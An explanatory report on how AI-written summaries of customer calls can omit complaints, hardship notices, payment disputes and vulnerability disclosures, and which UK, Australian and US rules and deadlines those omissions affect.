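# Consequential omissions in AI summaries of customer complaints and hardship signals

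## What is an AI summary of a customer contact, and what counts as an omission?

An AI summary of a customer contact is a short text that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes about one phone call, chat or email exchange between a company and a customer. The company usually saves it as the case note, which colleagues read when the customer next gets in touch. Before such tools, the human employee who took the call, known in contact centres as the agent, typed the note. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool Airbnb built for its support staff and cites an industry estimate that writing notes takes roughly 10% of the time an agent spends on a case.

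Banks now use these summaries on a large scale. Barclays US Consumer Bank announced in February 2026 that generative AI had summarised more than eight million customer calls since October 2025. Its summaries cover the reason for the call, the actions taken and the next steps, and give context to agents who later deal with the same customer. The bank says that qualified agents make all decisions about accounts. This is a real safeguard, but the agents base those decisions partly on the summaries. In Britain, NatWest reported the same month that AI had saved its retail business more than 70,000 hours through automated call summaries and simplified complaint responses. Neither announcement includes a figure for how often summaries omit something important.

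A related kind of tool works while the customer is still on the line. More than 18,000 Bank of America representatives use an assistant that summarises why a client is calling and recommends next steps (Bank of America, 2026). The representative can correct the summary by asking another question, whereas anyone who reads a saved note later has to rely on it as the record of the call.

### From the conversation to the saved note

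A phone call has to be recorded and transcribed before a language model can summarise it. In Amazon's contact-centre product, according to AWS's *View generative AI-powered post-contact summaries in Connect Customer*, an administrator switches on recording for both agent and customer, then speech analytics, then the summary feature. Some contacts still get no summary, because the software skips calls in which one party said nothing and can fail when too many summaries are running at once or when unredacted personal information triggers a safety filter. In those cases an error message appears in place of the summary, so the reader at least knows it is missing.

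Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, a step that chats and emails don't need. Tower (2026), a New Zealand insurer, transcribes every sales, service and claims call in real time, and argues that staff are less likely to miss details if they don't have to type while listening. That's a fair point, since people leave things out of notes too. But transcripts of real calls are noisy, and *DACP* (Fu, Khasanova and colleagues, 2025), a study from the business-phone company Dialpad, treats this as a central difficulty in summarising phone conversations. If the recogniser drops or garbles a remark, the summariser may have no usable record of it.

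The model then receives the transcript and instructions. The prompt that Fu and colleagues print for support calls is a single sentence requesting a summary of a chosen length, in a chosen format such as bullet points, "without assessing its quality". It doesn't specify which facts matter, so the selection is left to the model. Other products use a template. Microsoft's *Customize Copilot conversation summaries* lists five headings for a structured summary: root cause, customer issue, troubleshooting steps, outcome and error codes. A complaint or a lost job could be recorded under "customer issue", but no heading is specifically for either. An administrator can also turn on a setting that hides any heading for which the software found nothing. This makes the note tidier but removes a blank space that might have prompted an agent to check for missing information.

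Most tools write the summary once, when the contact ends. Airbnb's tool adds bullet points as the case develops. Its prompt contains the case data, the full history across chat, calls and email, and the bullets already accepted, and the model adds only what is new. A second, smaller model then removes bullets it classes as trivial, such as acknowledgements. It keeps those that describe the customer's problem, context or actions, and those in which the agent asks a follow-up question or offers a solution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this filter sometimes misclassifies bullets and can cause omissions, so a fact can be missing from the summary even if the first model included it.

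The agent then has a chance to correct the draft. In a training example from Salesforce, an agent finishes a chat, asks for a draft, reads it, changes a word or two and clicks Save. In ServiceNow, the agent cannot edit the generated summary itself, but can copy it into the work notes and edit it there before saving. Both designs rely on the agent to notice from memory what the draft leaves out.

The last step is storing the summary, often in more than one place. In Amazon's product, managers can find it on their search pages, and developers can send it to other companies' systems. Microsoft's software can use the stored conversation summary as an input when it later summarizes the whole case, according to Microsoft's *Manage fields for case summaries*.

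### One call, three summaries

In an invented example, a woman phones her credit-card provider. The agent checks her identity, tells her the balance and the date of her next payment, changes her address and orders a new card. During the call, she also mentions several problems. She is upset about a late fee because the app failed when she tried to pay and she then spent hours on hold. She has lost her job and cannot make the next payment. She does not recognise a £60 payment on her statement. She also has panic attacks, which make phone calls hard for her.

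The call establishes twelve facts. Eight are routine, and the other four are legally significant, meaning that each can start or change a duty the firm owes her under law or regulation. The table shows which facts each of three possible summaries keeps.

| Fact established in the call | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent checked her identity | kept | left out | kept |
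| 2. She asked for her balance | kept | left out | kept |
| 3. Agent gave the balance | kept | left out | kept |
| 4. She asked when the next payment is due | kept | left out | kept |
| 5. Agent gave the date | kept | kept | kept |
| 6. Agent updated her address | kept | kept | kept |
| 7. Agent ordered a new card | kept | kept | kept |
| 8. Agent gave the delivery time | kept | kept | kept |
| 9. She is upset about a late fee after an app failure and hours on hold | left out | kept | kept |
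| 10. She has lost her job and cannot make the next payment | left out | kept | left out |
| 11. She does not recognise a £60 payment | left out | kept | kept |
| 12. She has panic attacks that make phone calls hard | left out | kept | kept |

As case notes, they might read like this.

> **Summary A.** Customer passed identity checks. She asked for her balance (£1,240) and next payment date (14 May), and agent gave both. Agent updated her address, ordered a new card and told her to expect it within five working days.

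> **Summary B.** The customer is upset about a late fee. The app failed when she tried to pay, and she then spent hours on hold. The agent told her the next payment is due on 14 May. She has lost her job and cannot make that payment. She does not recognise a £60 payment. She has panic attacks that make phone calls hard. The agent updated her address, ordered a new card and told her to expect it within five working days.

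> **Summary C.** The customer passed identity checks. She asked for her balance and next payment date, and the agent gave both (£1,240, 14 May). She is upset about a late fee. The app failed when she tried to pay, and she then spent hours on hold. She does not recognise a £60 payment. She has panic attacks that make phone calls hard. The agent updated her address, ordered a new card and told her to expect the card within five working days.

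Every sentence in all three is true. What happens next is quite different.

A colleague who reads Summary A thinks the matter is settled and closes the contact, so nobody looks into the fee or the £60. When no payment arrives on 14 May, the provider may well add a second late fee and start phoning her about the debt.

After reading Summary B, the same colleague logs a complaint, opens an enquiry into the £60 and asks the team that handles payment difficulties to write to the customer before 14 May. If they need the balance, they look it up in the account.

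Summary C leads to most of the right actions. The colleague logs the complaint, opens the enquiry and writes to her instead of ringing. But they also expect a payment on 14 May, and when it doesn't arrive they treat it as an ordinary missed payment by a customer who gave no warning. Summary C looks careful, so a reader would probably have less reason to check the recording than with a thin note like Summary A.

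### Omission, fabrication and what a summary may leave out

An omission is something the conversation established that the summary does not record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) define the term in almost the same way for AI-written medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A fabrication is something in the summary that the conversation does not support. For example, it would be a fabrication if Summary B included a refund of the late fee by the agent. Altered facts are also fabrications, such as "Customer reports a fraudulent £60 payment" when she said only that she did not recognise the payment.

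Some summaries are close to the border between omission and fabrication. Suppose a customer complains angrily about a late fee. The note "late fee discussed" is an omission because it mentions the fee but leaves out her anger. "Customer asked how late fees work" is a fabrication because she never asked that, and it also hides the omission of her anger. Someone reading either note would not know that she had complained.

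Fox and colleagues also grade omissions by whether the fact is missing from the note entirely, survives as a fragment, or is stated elsewhere in the note. If Summary C included "customer worried about 14 May payment", a fragment of the job loss would remain, and an alert colleague might ask about it.

Omissions are harder to check for than fabrications. A checker can look for support in the transcript for each sentence of the summary, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital summaries, therefore splits the task into two judgments: whether a piece of content belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. *CARE* (2026), a checking system for medical summaries, uses the same two judgments and treats content with high importance and low coverage as a likely omission.

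That division also applies to customer service, since nothing in it depends on medicine, but the standard for what belongs in a summary is harder to transfer. Lin and colleagues learned their standard from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. A bank that copied the method would reproduce its past note-takers' habits, including any habit of leaving out grumbles.

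Every summary has to leave something out. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise medical note can legitimately omit facts, and Airbnb wrote the same principle into its guidelines for the people who grade its summaries. Under those guidelines, a summary needs only the key information the next agent requires to understand and handle the case. Graders should not mark it down for missing the identity check, the call-recording notice, or details the case system already holds, such as the customer's name. By that standard, the four facts missing from Summary B are harmless omissions. The guidelines also class the "negotiation process between agent and user" as non-key, but graders would need some care here, because a customer arguing over a fee is likely to voice a complaint.

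An omission is consequential when someone who had heard the call would act differently from someone who has only read the note. Whether an omission is consequential can depend on what the note is for. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system that summarises the main reason for each call in 15 to 20 words. Its scoring penalises longer outputs because a second or third reason blurs the topic groups that managers use to spot trends. That is sensible for counting calls by topic, but the woman in the invented call had at least four reasons to want something done, and a summary designed to give only one would be a poor guide to what the company owes her.

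A company also can't assume that graders will agree on which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models given a written rubric reached 0.662, but they were a different pair grading a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. The details in both tests were also medical. Even so, a bank would be wise to write down which remarks its summaries must keep before anyone starts grading them.

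### Three terms for measuring summaries

A summary's faithfulness is the share of its statements that the conversation supports, and its completeness is the share of the conversation's relevant facts that the summary keeps. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. Companies use LLM judges because people cannot read thousands of transcripts a day.

A company's version of these measures can be narrower than the general definition. Airbnb's completeness score averages the answers to three yes-or-no questions about whether the summary covers the customer's issue, the agent's promises and the agent's solutions. A lost job or an illness counts only if the judge considers it part of the issue. On the promises question, the judge is instructed to answer "Yes" (complete) when the summary mentions no specific commitment or follow-up action. Read literally, this instruction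 gives full marks on that question to a summary that omits a promise the agent made.

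## Which remarks by a customer have legal consequences?

The credit-card customer in the invented call made four remarks with legal consequences, about a late fee, her job loss, a £60 payment and her panic attacks. Some remarks like these start a deadline as soon as the customer says them aloud. Some have little formal effect until she puts them in writing. Others start no deadline but change how the firm has to treat her.

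Her provider is British, so only UK rules would bind it. The same call to an Australian or US lender might have had different consequences. Australian law attaches a fixed deadline to a hardship notice, and two US rules on disputed payments differ on whether a phone call is enough.

### The late fee

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders and insurers, defines a complaint in its rulebook's glossary. The entry *complaint* (FCA) covers any expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, or about a failure to provide one, that meets two conditions. The customer must allege that she has suffered, or may suffer, financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The matter must also fall within the jurisdiction of the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that decides disputes between consumers and financial firms. She can complain in speech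 or in writing, or have someone else complain for her, and the complaint doesn't have to be justified.

The customer's remark about the late fee almost certainly qualifies as a complaint, whether or not she uses that word. The fee is a financial loss, even if the contract allowed the provider to charge it. Ten minutes on hold might not be "material" inconvenience, but several hours probably would be.

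The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* require a firm that receives a complaint to acknowledge it promptly in writing. Within eight weeks the firm must normally send a final response that accepts the complaint, offers redress without accepting the complaint, or rejects it with reasons. If the firm isn't ready by then, it must explain why in writing and tell the customer she can now go to the ombudsman. For complaints about payment services or electronic money, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. One phone call can produce two deadlines, because when only part of a complaint concerns payments, the shorter limit applies to that part.

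The definition of a complaint also affects whether a customer can go to the ombudsman, because the customer usually has to complain to the firm first. *A Practical Guide to Financial Ombudsman Service Claims* (Temple and Airey, 2025) covers the definition before the ombudsman's jurisdiction because the concept appears throughout the FCA's complaint rules.

Not every unhappy remark meets the FCA's definition of a complaint. In *Davis v Lloyds Bank plc* (Court of Appeal, 2021), a customer had bought two interest-rate swaps, contracts meant to manage the risk of interest rates moving. Lloyds later reviewed its sales of these products under an agreement with the regulator and invited him to take part. In an email to the bank in November 2013, Mr Davis asked whether he would have been better off without the swaps and answered "emphatically yes". He added that they had not been the appropriate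 products and asked why the bank had never offered him a more suitable one. Years later he sued over how Lloyds had run the review, and his case depended on having made a complaint under the FCA's definition.

The court held that he had not. Lord Justice Lewison compared him to a householder who insures against fire and never has one. Paying the premium leaves the householder poorer, but it doesn't make him dissatisfied with the policy. Mr Davis hadn't alleged a loss either. He had asked for information to work out the extent, "if at all", to which the swaps had reduced his net worth. The words "may suffer" in the definition didn't help him, because they refer to future loss, not to doubt about whether a past loss occurred.

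The test in *Davis* is what the words would convey to a reasonable recipient in context. Mr Davis was answering the bank's invitation to supply information for a review, which he could join without complaining. A woman who rings her card provider and says she is upset about a fee is in a different position, and she has named her loss. Her case would be harder to decide if she had only asked, "Would I have avoided the fee if I'd rung last week?"

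Whether a remark is a complaint can depend on a phrase like "if at all", the customer's tone, or who raised the subject. A summariser could easily keep the topic but drop all of these, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the summary. A complaint is even harder to identify when the dissatisfaction is spread over several calls. The Court of Appeal accepted that a series of communications can contain a complaint, but refused to let Mr Davis build one from scattered statements taken out of context. It reasoned that, because complaints start deadlines, people need to be able to identify when one was made "without a retrospective sift through a mass of material".

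Australia defines a complaint differently. *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020), or RG 271, contains the complaint standards of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial services regulator. The standards took effect in October 2021. RG 271 defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction made to or about an organisation, related to its products, services, staff or complaint handling, "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected or legally required". The customer doesn't have to write anything down or use the words "complaint" or "dispute". An expectation is implicit if the way she raises the matter implies that she reasonably expects the firm to respond or act.

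The Australian definition of a complaint, in RG 271, doesn't require the customer to allege a loss. Mr Davis explicitly asked for a response when he told the bank he would like to know why it had never offered him the alternative. Under that definition, the only dispute would have been whether he was dissatisfied, and he might have won it.

ASIC does not treat survey feedback as a complaint, nor reports that merely alert a firm to something, such as a damaged cash machine. *Think your clients aren't complaining* (2026), in the trade publication AdviserVoice, says that a client who vents about market volatility isn't necessarily complaining about the adviser, but one who has had to chase the same request three times almost certainly is. It also reports that ASIC found some firms believed they had to report only serious matters, compensation claims or problems they couldn't settle at once.

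An Australian firm has 30 calendar days to respond to a standard complaint, and ASIC expects it to acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours or one business day, or as soon as practicable. ASIC's *Summary of changes to RG 271* (2021) clarifies that the day of receipt doesn't count towards the time limit. ASIC also warns firms not to classify a complaint as "feedback", an "inquiry" or a "comment" merely because the customer made it orally. A summariser that records a complaint as "customer gave feedback on the app" misclassifies it in this way, probably without anyone having decided to do so.

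### The lost job

Section 72 of Australia's National Credit Code, a schedule to the *National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), lets a borrower give a hardship notice by telling the lender, "orally or in writing", that she believes she is, or will be, unable to meet her obligations under a credit contract. She doesn't have to fill in a form or wait until she has missed a payment.

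The lender then has 21 days after the day it receives the notice to give her its decision or ask for more information. It can refuse to change the contract if, for example, it reasonably believes that she could not keep up even with lower payments. If it refuses, it must give her written reasons and tell her how to reach the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's ombudsman scheme for financial services. If the two sides agree to defer or reduce payments for no more than 90 days, the lender doesn't have to send the formal notice of its decision.

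Suppose the woman had called an Australian lender on 1 May. ASIC's *FAQs* on consumer credit start the count on the following day, so the lender would have until 22 May. If it asked her for information that day, she would have until 12 June to supply it. If she sent nothing, the lender's decision would be due by 19 June, 28 days after the request. If she replied on 12 June, it would be due by 3 July. Her next payment falls on 14 May, so she could miss it while the lender was still within its time limit.

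A hardship notice also restricts when the lender can begin enforcement proceedings. The *Consumer Credit Legislation Amendment (Enhancements) Act 2012* (Parliament of Australia, 2012) added section 89A to the Code. Where the law requires a default notice before enforcement, the lender must not begin proceedings until it has told the borrower that the two sides have not agreed to change the contract and a further 14 days have passed. Exceptions apply to repeat hardship notices given within four months on much the same grounds, and to mortgaged goods that the borrower may be about to remove or that need urgent protection. The lender can still send ordinary payment reminders, since these are not enforcement proceedings.

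The woman in the invented call gave both the cause and the consequence, so there is little doubt that she gave a hardship notice. "I've just lost my job" is less clear, because section 72 refers to notice of an inability to pay and a person without a job may have savings. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Making a request for financial hardship*, written for borrowers, interprets the section broadly and treats any email, text or phone conversation that identifies difficulty with repayments as a hardship notice. A lender might argue that difficulty is not the same as inability. It would be safer to ask the borrower a follow-up question, which a colleague can do later only if the remark is in the note.

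A customer can also complain and give a hardship notice in the same call. RG 271 sets a 21-day limit, instead of the usual 30 days, for credit complaints that involve a hardship notice. If the summary mentions her anger about the fee but omits the lost job, as a slightly shorter version of Summary C might, the complaints team would probably work to the wrong deadline.

### The £60 payment

In the United States, the legal effect of "I don't recognise this payment" depends partly on whether the payment was on a debit or credit card. Regulation E covers electronic fund transfers, including debit-card purchases and cash withdrawals. Regulation Z covers credit cards and other consumer credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with an official commentary.

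Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of Regulation E, a bank must act on "any oral or written notice of error" that it receives within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the error. The notice must allow the bank to identify the customer and her account. It must also indicate why she thinks there is an error and, as far as possible, the error's type, date and amount.

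The bank then has 10 business days to decide whether an error occurred. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount to her account within those 10 business days, subject to a few exceptions. For debit-card purchases in shops, the limit is 90 days instead of 45. After it finishes investigating, the bank has three business days to report the result and, if it finds an error, one business day to correct it.

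A bank may ask the customer to confirm an oral notice of an error in writing within 10 business days, but it cannot wait for the confirmation before it starts investigating (CFPB, *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*). If the confirmation never arrives, the bank may withhold the provisional credit but must still investigate.

A customer who asks whether a payment has left her account, without asserting an error, doesn't start the procedure. Nor does a routine question about her balance. "I don't recognise this" goes further than either, and the definition of error also includes a request to determine whether an error exists, so the remark would most likely be enough to start the procedure. A note that read "customer asked about a £60 payment" would make it look like a routine inquiry.

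Regulation Z is stricter about form. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines a billing error notice as a written notice that the card company receives, at the address it has disclosed for such notices, within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. The company may choose to accept electronic notices too. It must acknowledge a valid notice within 30 days and resolve the matter within two complete billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. Until the matter is resolved, the company may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as delinquent for withholding it.

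A debit-card customer who reports an error by phone can start a 10-day investigation, but a credit-card customer who says the same thing isn't protected by the billing-error procedure until she writes. She may not know this. If the agent doesn't tell her, and the summary leaves out what would prompt a colleague to, she could wait for an answer until the 60 days for writing run out. She would then lose that protection because of the omission, even though the company had missed no billing-error deadline. She wouldn't necessarily have to pay, because Regulation Z has separate rules on liability for unauthorised card use that don't depend on this procedure.

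### The panic attacks

The FCA's guidance FG21/1, published in February 2021, describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't act with appropriate care. It groups the causes under health, life events, low resilience and low capability. The woman in the invented call mentioned two of these, a health problem (phone calls give her panic attacks) and a life event (losing her job). No British rule sets a deadline for responding to the remark about panic attacks. FG21/1 isn't binding, but the FCA uses it to explain what it expects of firms, including that staff can record customers' needs and find them later.

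The Consumer Duty, which first took effect in July 2023, is binding and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. A firm owes this duty to every retail customer, but what it requires in practice changes when a customer discloses a vulnerability. Once a customer has explained her panic attacks, harm from repeated phone calls about a missed payment is foreseeable, and the firm can easily avoid it by writing to her instead.

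If the attacks are serious and long-lasting enough to count as a disability, the Equality Act 2010 may also require the provider to make reasonable adjustments. That law sets no fixed response period for a case like hers either. In practice, the deadline is the firm's next contact with her, which might be the following morning.

Health information has special protection under UK data protection law, and a firm may reasonably want to keep a diagnosis out of a summary that hundreds of staff can open. But the next colleague could act on "Prefers letters, finds phone calls very difficult" without knowing the diagnosis.

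### Does the duty lapse if the summary omits the remark?

Summary A left out all four remarks, but this arguably does not change what the firm owes. If a duty starts when the firm receives a notice, it starts during the call, when the customer speaks to someone whose job is to take calls for the firm. The software writes the summary afterwards, so an omission cannot undo the receipt. The firm is unaware of the duty but still has it, and any deadline continues to run.

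RG 271 gives this argument its clearest support. ASIC specifies that the customer's expression of dissatisfaction triggers the obligation, "not the referral of a complaint to a specialist complaints or IDR team" (internal dispute resolution). A case note is one way a complaint reaches such a team, so if the obligation applies without a referral, it presumably also applies when the note omits the complaint.

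The FCA's time limits also run from receipt of the complaint. Under *Davis*, a remark's meaning depends on how a hypothetical reasonable recipient would understand it, so the meaning does not change if the real agent missed the remark or the summariser dropped it. The Court of Appeal also did not treat the bank's own label as decisive. Lloyds had logged one of Mr Davis's later messages as a complaint, but the court examined the correspondence itself and found no complaint in the FCA's sense. For one 2013 phone call, it had a partial transcript of the recording. A firm whose file shows no complaint should likewise expect a court to examine the correspondence itself.

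Time under section 72 runs from the day of "receiving the hardship notice", and the section doesn't require anyone to log the notice. A lender could fairly object that it received no notice if the remark was too vague for a listener to recognise as one. The strength of that objection depends on what the borrower said and would be the same even if the summary were perfect.

If an AI summary omits a hardship notice and the lender doesn't otherwise know about it, the lender will not answer it. Under section 89A, the lender generally cannot begin enforcement until it has answered. Breaching this restriction is a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intention or carelessness. Australian law does allow a defence of honest and reasonable mistake of fact. If the lender argued that it had relied on its records, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely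 on an AI summary that nobody had checked against the call.

Regulation E uses similar language. The CFPB requires a bank to begin investigating promptly "upon receipt of an oral notice". A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number, but only if it maintains reasonable procedures for referring people who contact it another way, so an agent on the wrong line still has to redirect the caller. Section 1005.6 limits how much of an unauthorised transfer a customer must bear. Its rule on notice closely resembles the argument about receipt, because it treats notice as given once the customer has taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee actually receives the information.

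A customer's remark can trigger a legal duty that remains even if the summary omits the remark. This doesn't apply to Regulation Z's billing-error procedure, because a phone call doesn't trigger that duty. It applies only loosely to the Consumer Duty, which the firm already owed before the call. The question there is what the firm knew, or could reasonably have known, about the customer. A firm with a recording of a customer describing her panic attacks would have trouble arguing that it could not have known about them.

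An omission doesn't always lead to a breach, because the agent might have logged the complaint in another system or transferred the caller to the hardship team. But if the people who have to act rely only on the summary, the firm can miss a legal deadline that nobody there knew about.

A legal duty triggered by a customer's remark can be hard to enforce if the recording is gone and the summary omits the remark. Redfern Legal Centre's *Financial hardship* (2024), a factsheet for Australian borrowers, advises them to make notes of any conversation in which they give a hardship notice, but someone who has just lost her job may not think to do so. If the firm keeps the summary and deletes the recording, the omission will tend to favour the firm in a later dispute about what she said.

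### Remarks, rules and deadlines

The phrasings in the last column are invented. None of them contains the word "complaint", "hardship", "dispute" or "vulnerable".

| Remark | Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Typical indirect phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (UK) | FCA complaint rules, DISP 1.6 | The firm receives spoken or written dissatisfaction that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience | Prompt written acknowledgement; final response, or an explanation of the delay, within 8 weeks. For payment-service and e-money complaints, 15 business days, exceptionally 35 | "I was on hold for two hours and you still charged me." |
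| Complaint (Australia) | ASIC guide RG 271 | The firm receives spoken or written dissatisfaction to which the customer expects a response, even if only implicitly | Response within 30 calendar days for standard complaints; 21 for credit complaints involving a default or hardship notice, with extensions in some hardship cases | "This is the third time I've had to ask." |
| Hardship notice (Australia) | National Credit Code, section 72 | The lender receives spoken or written notice that the borrower cannot, or will not be able to, meet her obligations | Decision or request for information within 21 days after the day of receipt | "They let me go on Friday, so there won't be anything for you on the 14th." |
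| Dispute over an electronic payment (US) | Regulation E, § 1005.11 | The bank receives spoken or written notice of an error within 60 days of sending the statement | 10 business days to investigate; up to 45 days with provisional credit, or 90 for some payments | "Who are these people? I've never bought anything from them." |
| Dispute over a credit-card charge (US) | Regulation Z, § 1026.13 | The card company receives written notice at the disclosed address within 60 days of sending the statement; a phone call is not enough | Acknowledgement within 30 days; resolution within two billing cycles, at most 90 days | In a letter: "I was nowhere near that shop in March." |
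| Vulnerability disclosure (UK) | FCA guidance FG21/1 and the Consumer Duty | No single trigger; the firm already owes a duty, and the remark changes what it requires | No fixed period; in practice, before the next contact | "Sorry, I get into a state when the phone rings." |

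## Who relies on the summary after the call?

A legal deadline can start the moment a customer speaks, but most of the people who have to meet it were not on the call. They work from the case note, as do other software and managers and auditors who never deal with the customer. The table covers eight likely readers of Summary A, the version of the invented credit-card call that left out all four legally significant remarks. Firms divide this work differently, and some of these readers will also have other records.

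| Who or what reads the note | Purpose | Result when the remarks are absent |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent | To catch up before speaking to the customer | The agent sees a routine call about a balance and a new card, and asks nothing about the fee or the job |
| Complaint triage | To decide whether the contact contains a complaint and who should handle it | Nobody opens a complaint or works to the eight-week limit |
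| Vulnerability flag | To mark accounts that need different treatment | The account has no marker, and the firm keeps phoning |
| Collections | To decide how to pursue a missed payment | Standard reminders, calls and fees begin after 14 May |
| Quality checks | To score how the agent handled the contact | A reviewer who reads only the note finds nothing wrong |
| Complaint returns | To report complaint numbers to the regulator | The firm reports one complaint too few |
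| Analysis of causes | To find faults that affect many customers | The app failure is missing from the evidence |
| Later AI systems | To answer questions or write a new summary | The software works from a history with no fee, job loss, disputed payment or illness in it |

### Staff who deal with the customer next

The next agent has the best chance of recovering a lost remark because they can ask the customer about it, but Summary A gives them no reason to ask. If the customer says "as I told your colleague", the agent may check the recording. But she may assume the firm already knows and not mention it again, particularly if she found it hard to say the first time.

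Collections staff start with a missed payment, and Summary A makes it look worse by recording that the agent told the customer the payment date. She appears to have known when to pay and not bothered.

Software can do complaint triage, which is the sorting step. An omission in the summary does no harm at this stage if the software reads the transcript instead, but even a flawless classifier would find no complaint if it read Summary A.

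The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) accepted that AI routing and sentiment analysis can speed up responses, but warned that rigid or opaque algorithms could filter out "complex or non‑standard vulnerabilities". It was responding to the Mills Review, the FCA's inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. It wants the FCA to issue guidance calling on firms to show that their automated triage actively identifies vulnerable customers. Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, repeated the concern in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*.

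Neither document describes a case in which this happened, and the ombudsman says it receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer whose panic attacks were left out of a note would complain about the repeated calls and might never learn that a summary was involved. The warning also concerns routing rather than summarising, although a routing system that uses summaries could have both problems.

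### Quality checks, complaint returns and analysis of causes

A quality reviewer who listens to the recording can catch an omission, but only if that call is selected for review. Suppose a bank wants to check its complaint handling and picks calls whose summaries mention a complaint. The sample will exclude every call whose summary left the complaint out entirely. The bank could review hundreds of calls this way and mistakenly conclude that its staff log complaints properly.

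Firms also report complaint numbers to the regulator. The FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (PS25/19, 2025) replaces five existing complaint returns with one. All firms will report every six months, and the first period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027. The FCA will publish figures for individual firms that report 500 or more complaints.

In the new return, firms must also count all complaints from customers they have identified as being in vulnerable circumstances, whether or not the vulnerability has anything to do with the complaint. One of the FCA's examples is a customer with a hearing impairment who complains that an online portal is hard to navigate. Firms must separately count complaints that relate to, or arise from, their failure to consider or respond to a vulnerability. The example here is a customer who had disclosed early-stage dementia and complains that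 the firm used overly complex language. The FCA won't publish these two figures, but will use them to monitor how firms handle such complaints. It has also consulted on collecting them from payment firms, funeral plan providers and claims management companies.

An omission can distort both vulnerability figures. If the summary keeps the credit-card customer's complaint about the fee but leaves out her panic attacks, the firm may count the complaint without counting her as vulnerable. If the firm then keeps phoning her about the missed payment because of that omission, and she complains that she had asked it not to, her complaint belongs in the second figure, which counts such failures. But the complaint handler will find no disclosure in her file and may well decide that the firm had nothing to respond to, which would leave the failure out of that figure.

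A firm that loses complaints this way will look better in the published figures than a competitor with the same problems and more careful notes. To spot the difference, the FCA would need evidence beyond the firm's return, such as a large number of ombudsman cases about a firm that reported few complaints.

How omissions affect the analysis of causes depends on which remarks are left out. The FCA agrees with firms that complaint data, read in the context of a firm's business, helps them review root causes and decide what to improve. If a summariser dropped one complaint in twenty at random, the total would fall but the mix of causes would stay roughly the same, and an analyst would still see, for example, that the firm's app was failing. If it kept formal complaints and mostly dropped grumbles made in passing, the analyst would get the wrong mix. Long waits on hold might hardly appear, because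 people tend to mention them while calling about something else.

### Later AI systems and repeated summaries

Companies also give stored notes to other AI systems. A summary of one call can be used to write a summary of the whole case, as in Microsoft's product, and an assistant might use either to brief an agent. If the agent asks whether the customer has mentioned any trouble paying, an assistant relying on Summary A could reasonably answer "no", turning the first system's omission into a false statement. A careful assistant would answer that the notes record no such remark, which is true, but a busy agent may still take it as a "no".

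Losses can also build up. Suppose software writes four summaries in succession: a note of the call, a summary of the case, a summary of the account and a briefing for collections. It writes each from the previous one alone, and each keeps any remark that reaches it with probability 0.95. The chance that a remark survives all four is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.815

so about 19% of remarks are lost by the end. The 0.95 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. At 0.99 the loss would be about 4%.

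This calculation assumes that a remark that has survived one summary is no more likely than any other to survive the next. In practice, some remarks are probably more likely to survive than others. "I want to make a complaint" may get through every time, while "They let me go on Friday" is at risk every time. Suppose nine remarks in ten always survive and the other has a 50% chance of surviving each summary. The first summary still keeps 95% of all remarks. After four summaries, the total loss is about 9%, half the earlier figure, but about 94% of the vulnerable remarks are gone. The average loss could therefore look tolerable even if nearly all the indirect hardship notices had disappeared.

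The losses don't build up this way if each summary is written from the original conversation. Airbnb's tool, for example, gives the model the full case history each time.

### Why people miss an omission

An omission leaves no sentence to check, so nothing in the note prompts a reader to look further. A colleague reading Summary A would have to wonder whether a woman who rang about her balance had also lost her job, and nobody can do that for every note and every possible remark.

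Research on medical notes supports this. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is a good reason to keep people checking. These figures cover errors in general, so they don't establish that reviewers are equally good at finding omissions.

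Checking also takes time. *For the record* covers a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A contact-centre agent with callers waiting is unlikely to get that long, since the company bought the tool in large part to save time on notes. A clinician who has just seen the patient can also compare the draft with memory, but in customer service only the agent who took the call can do that.

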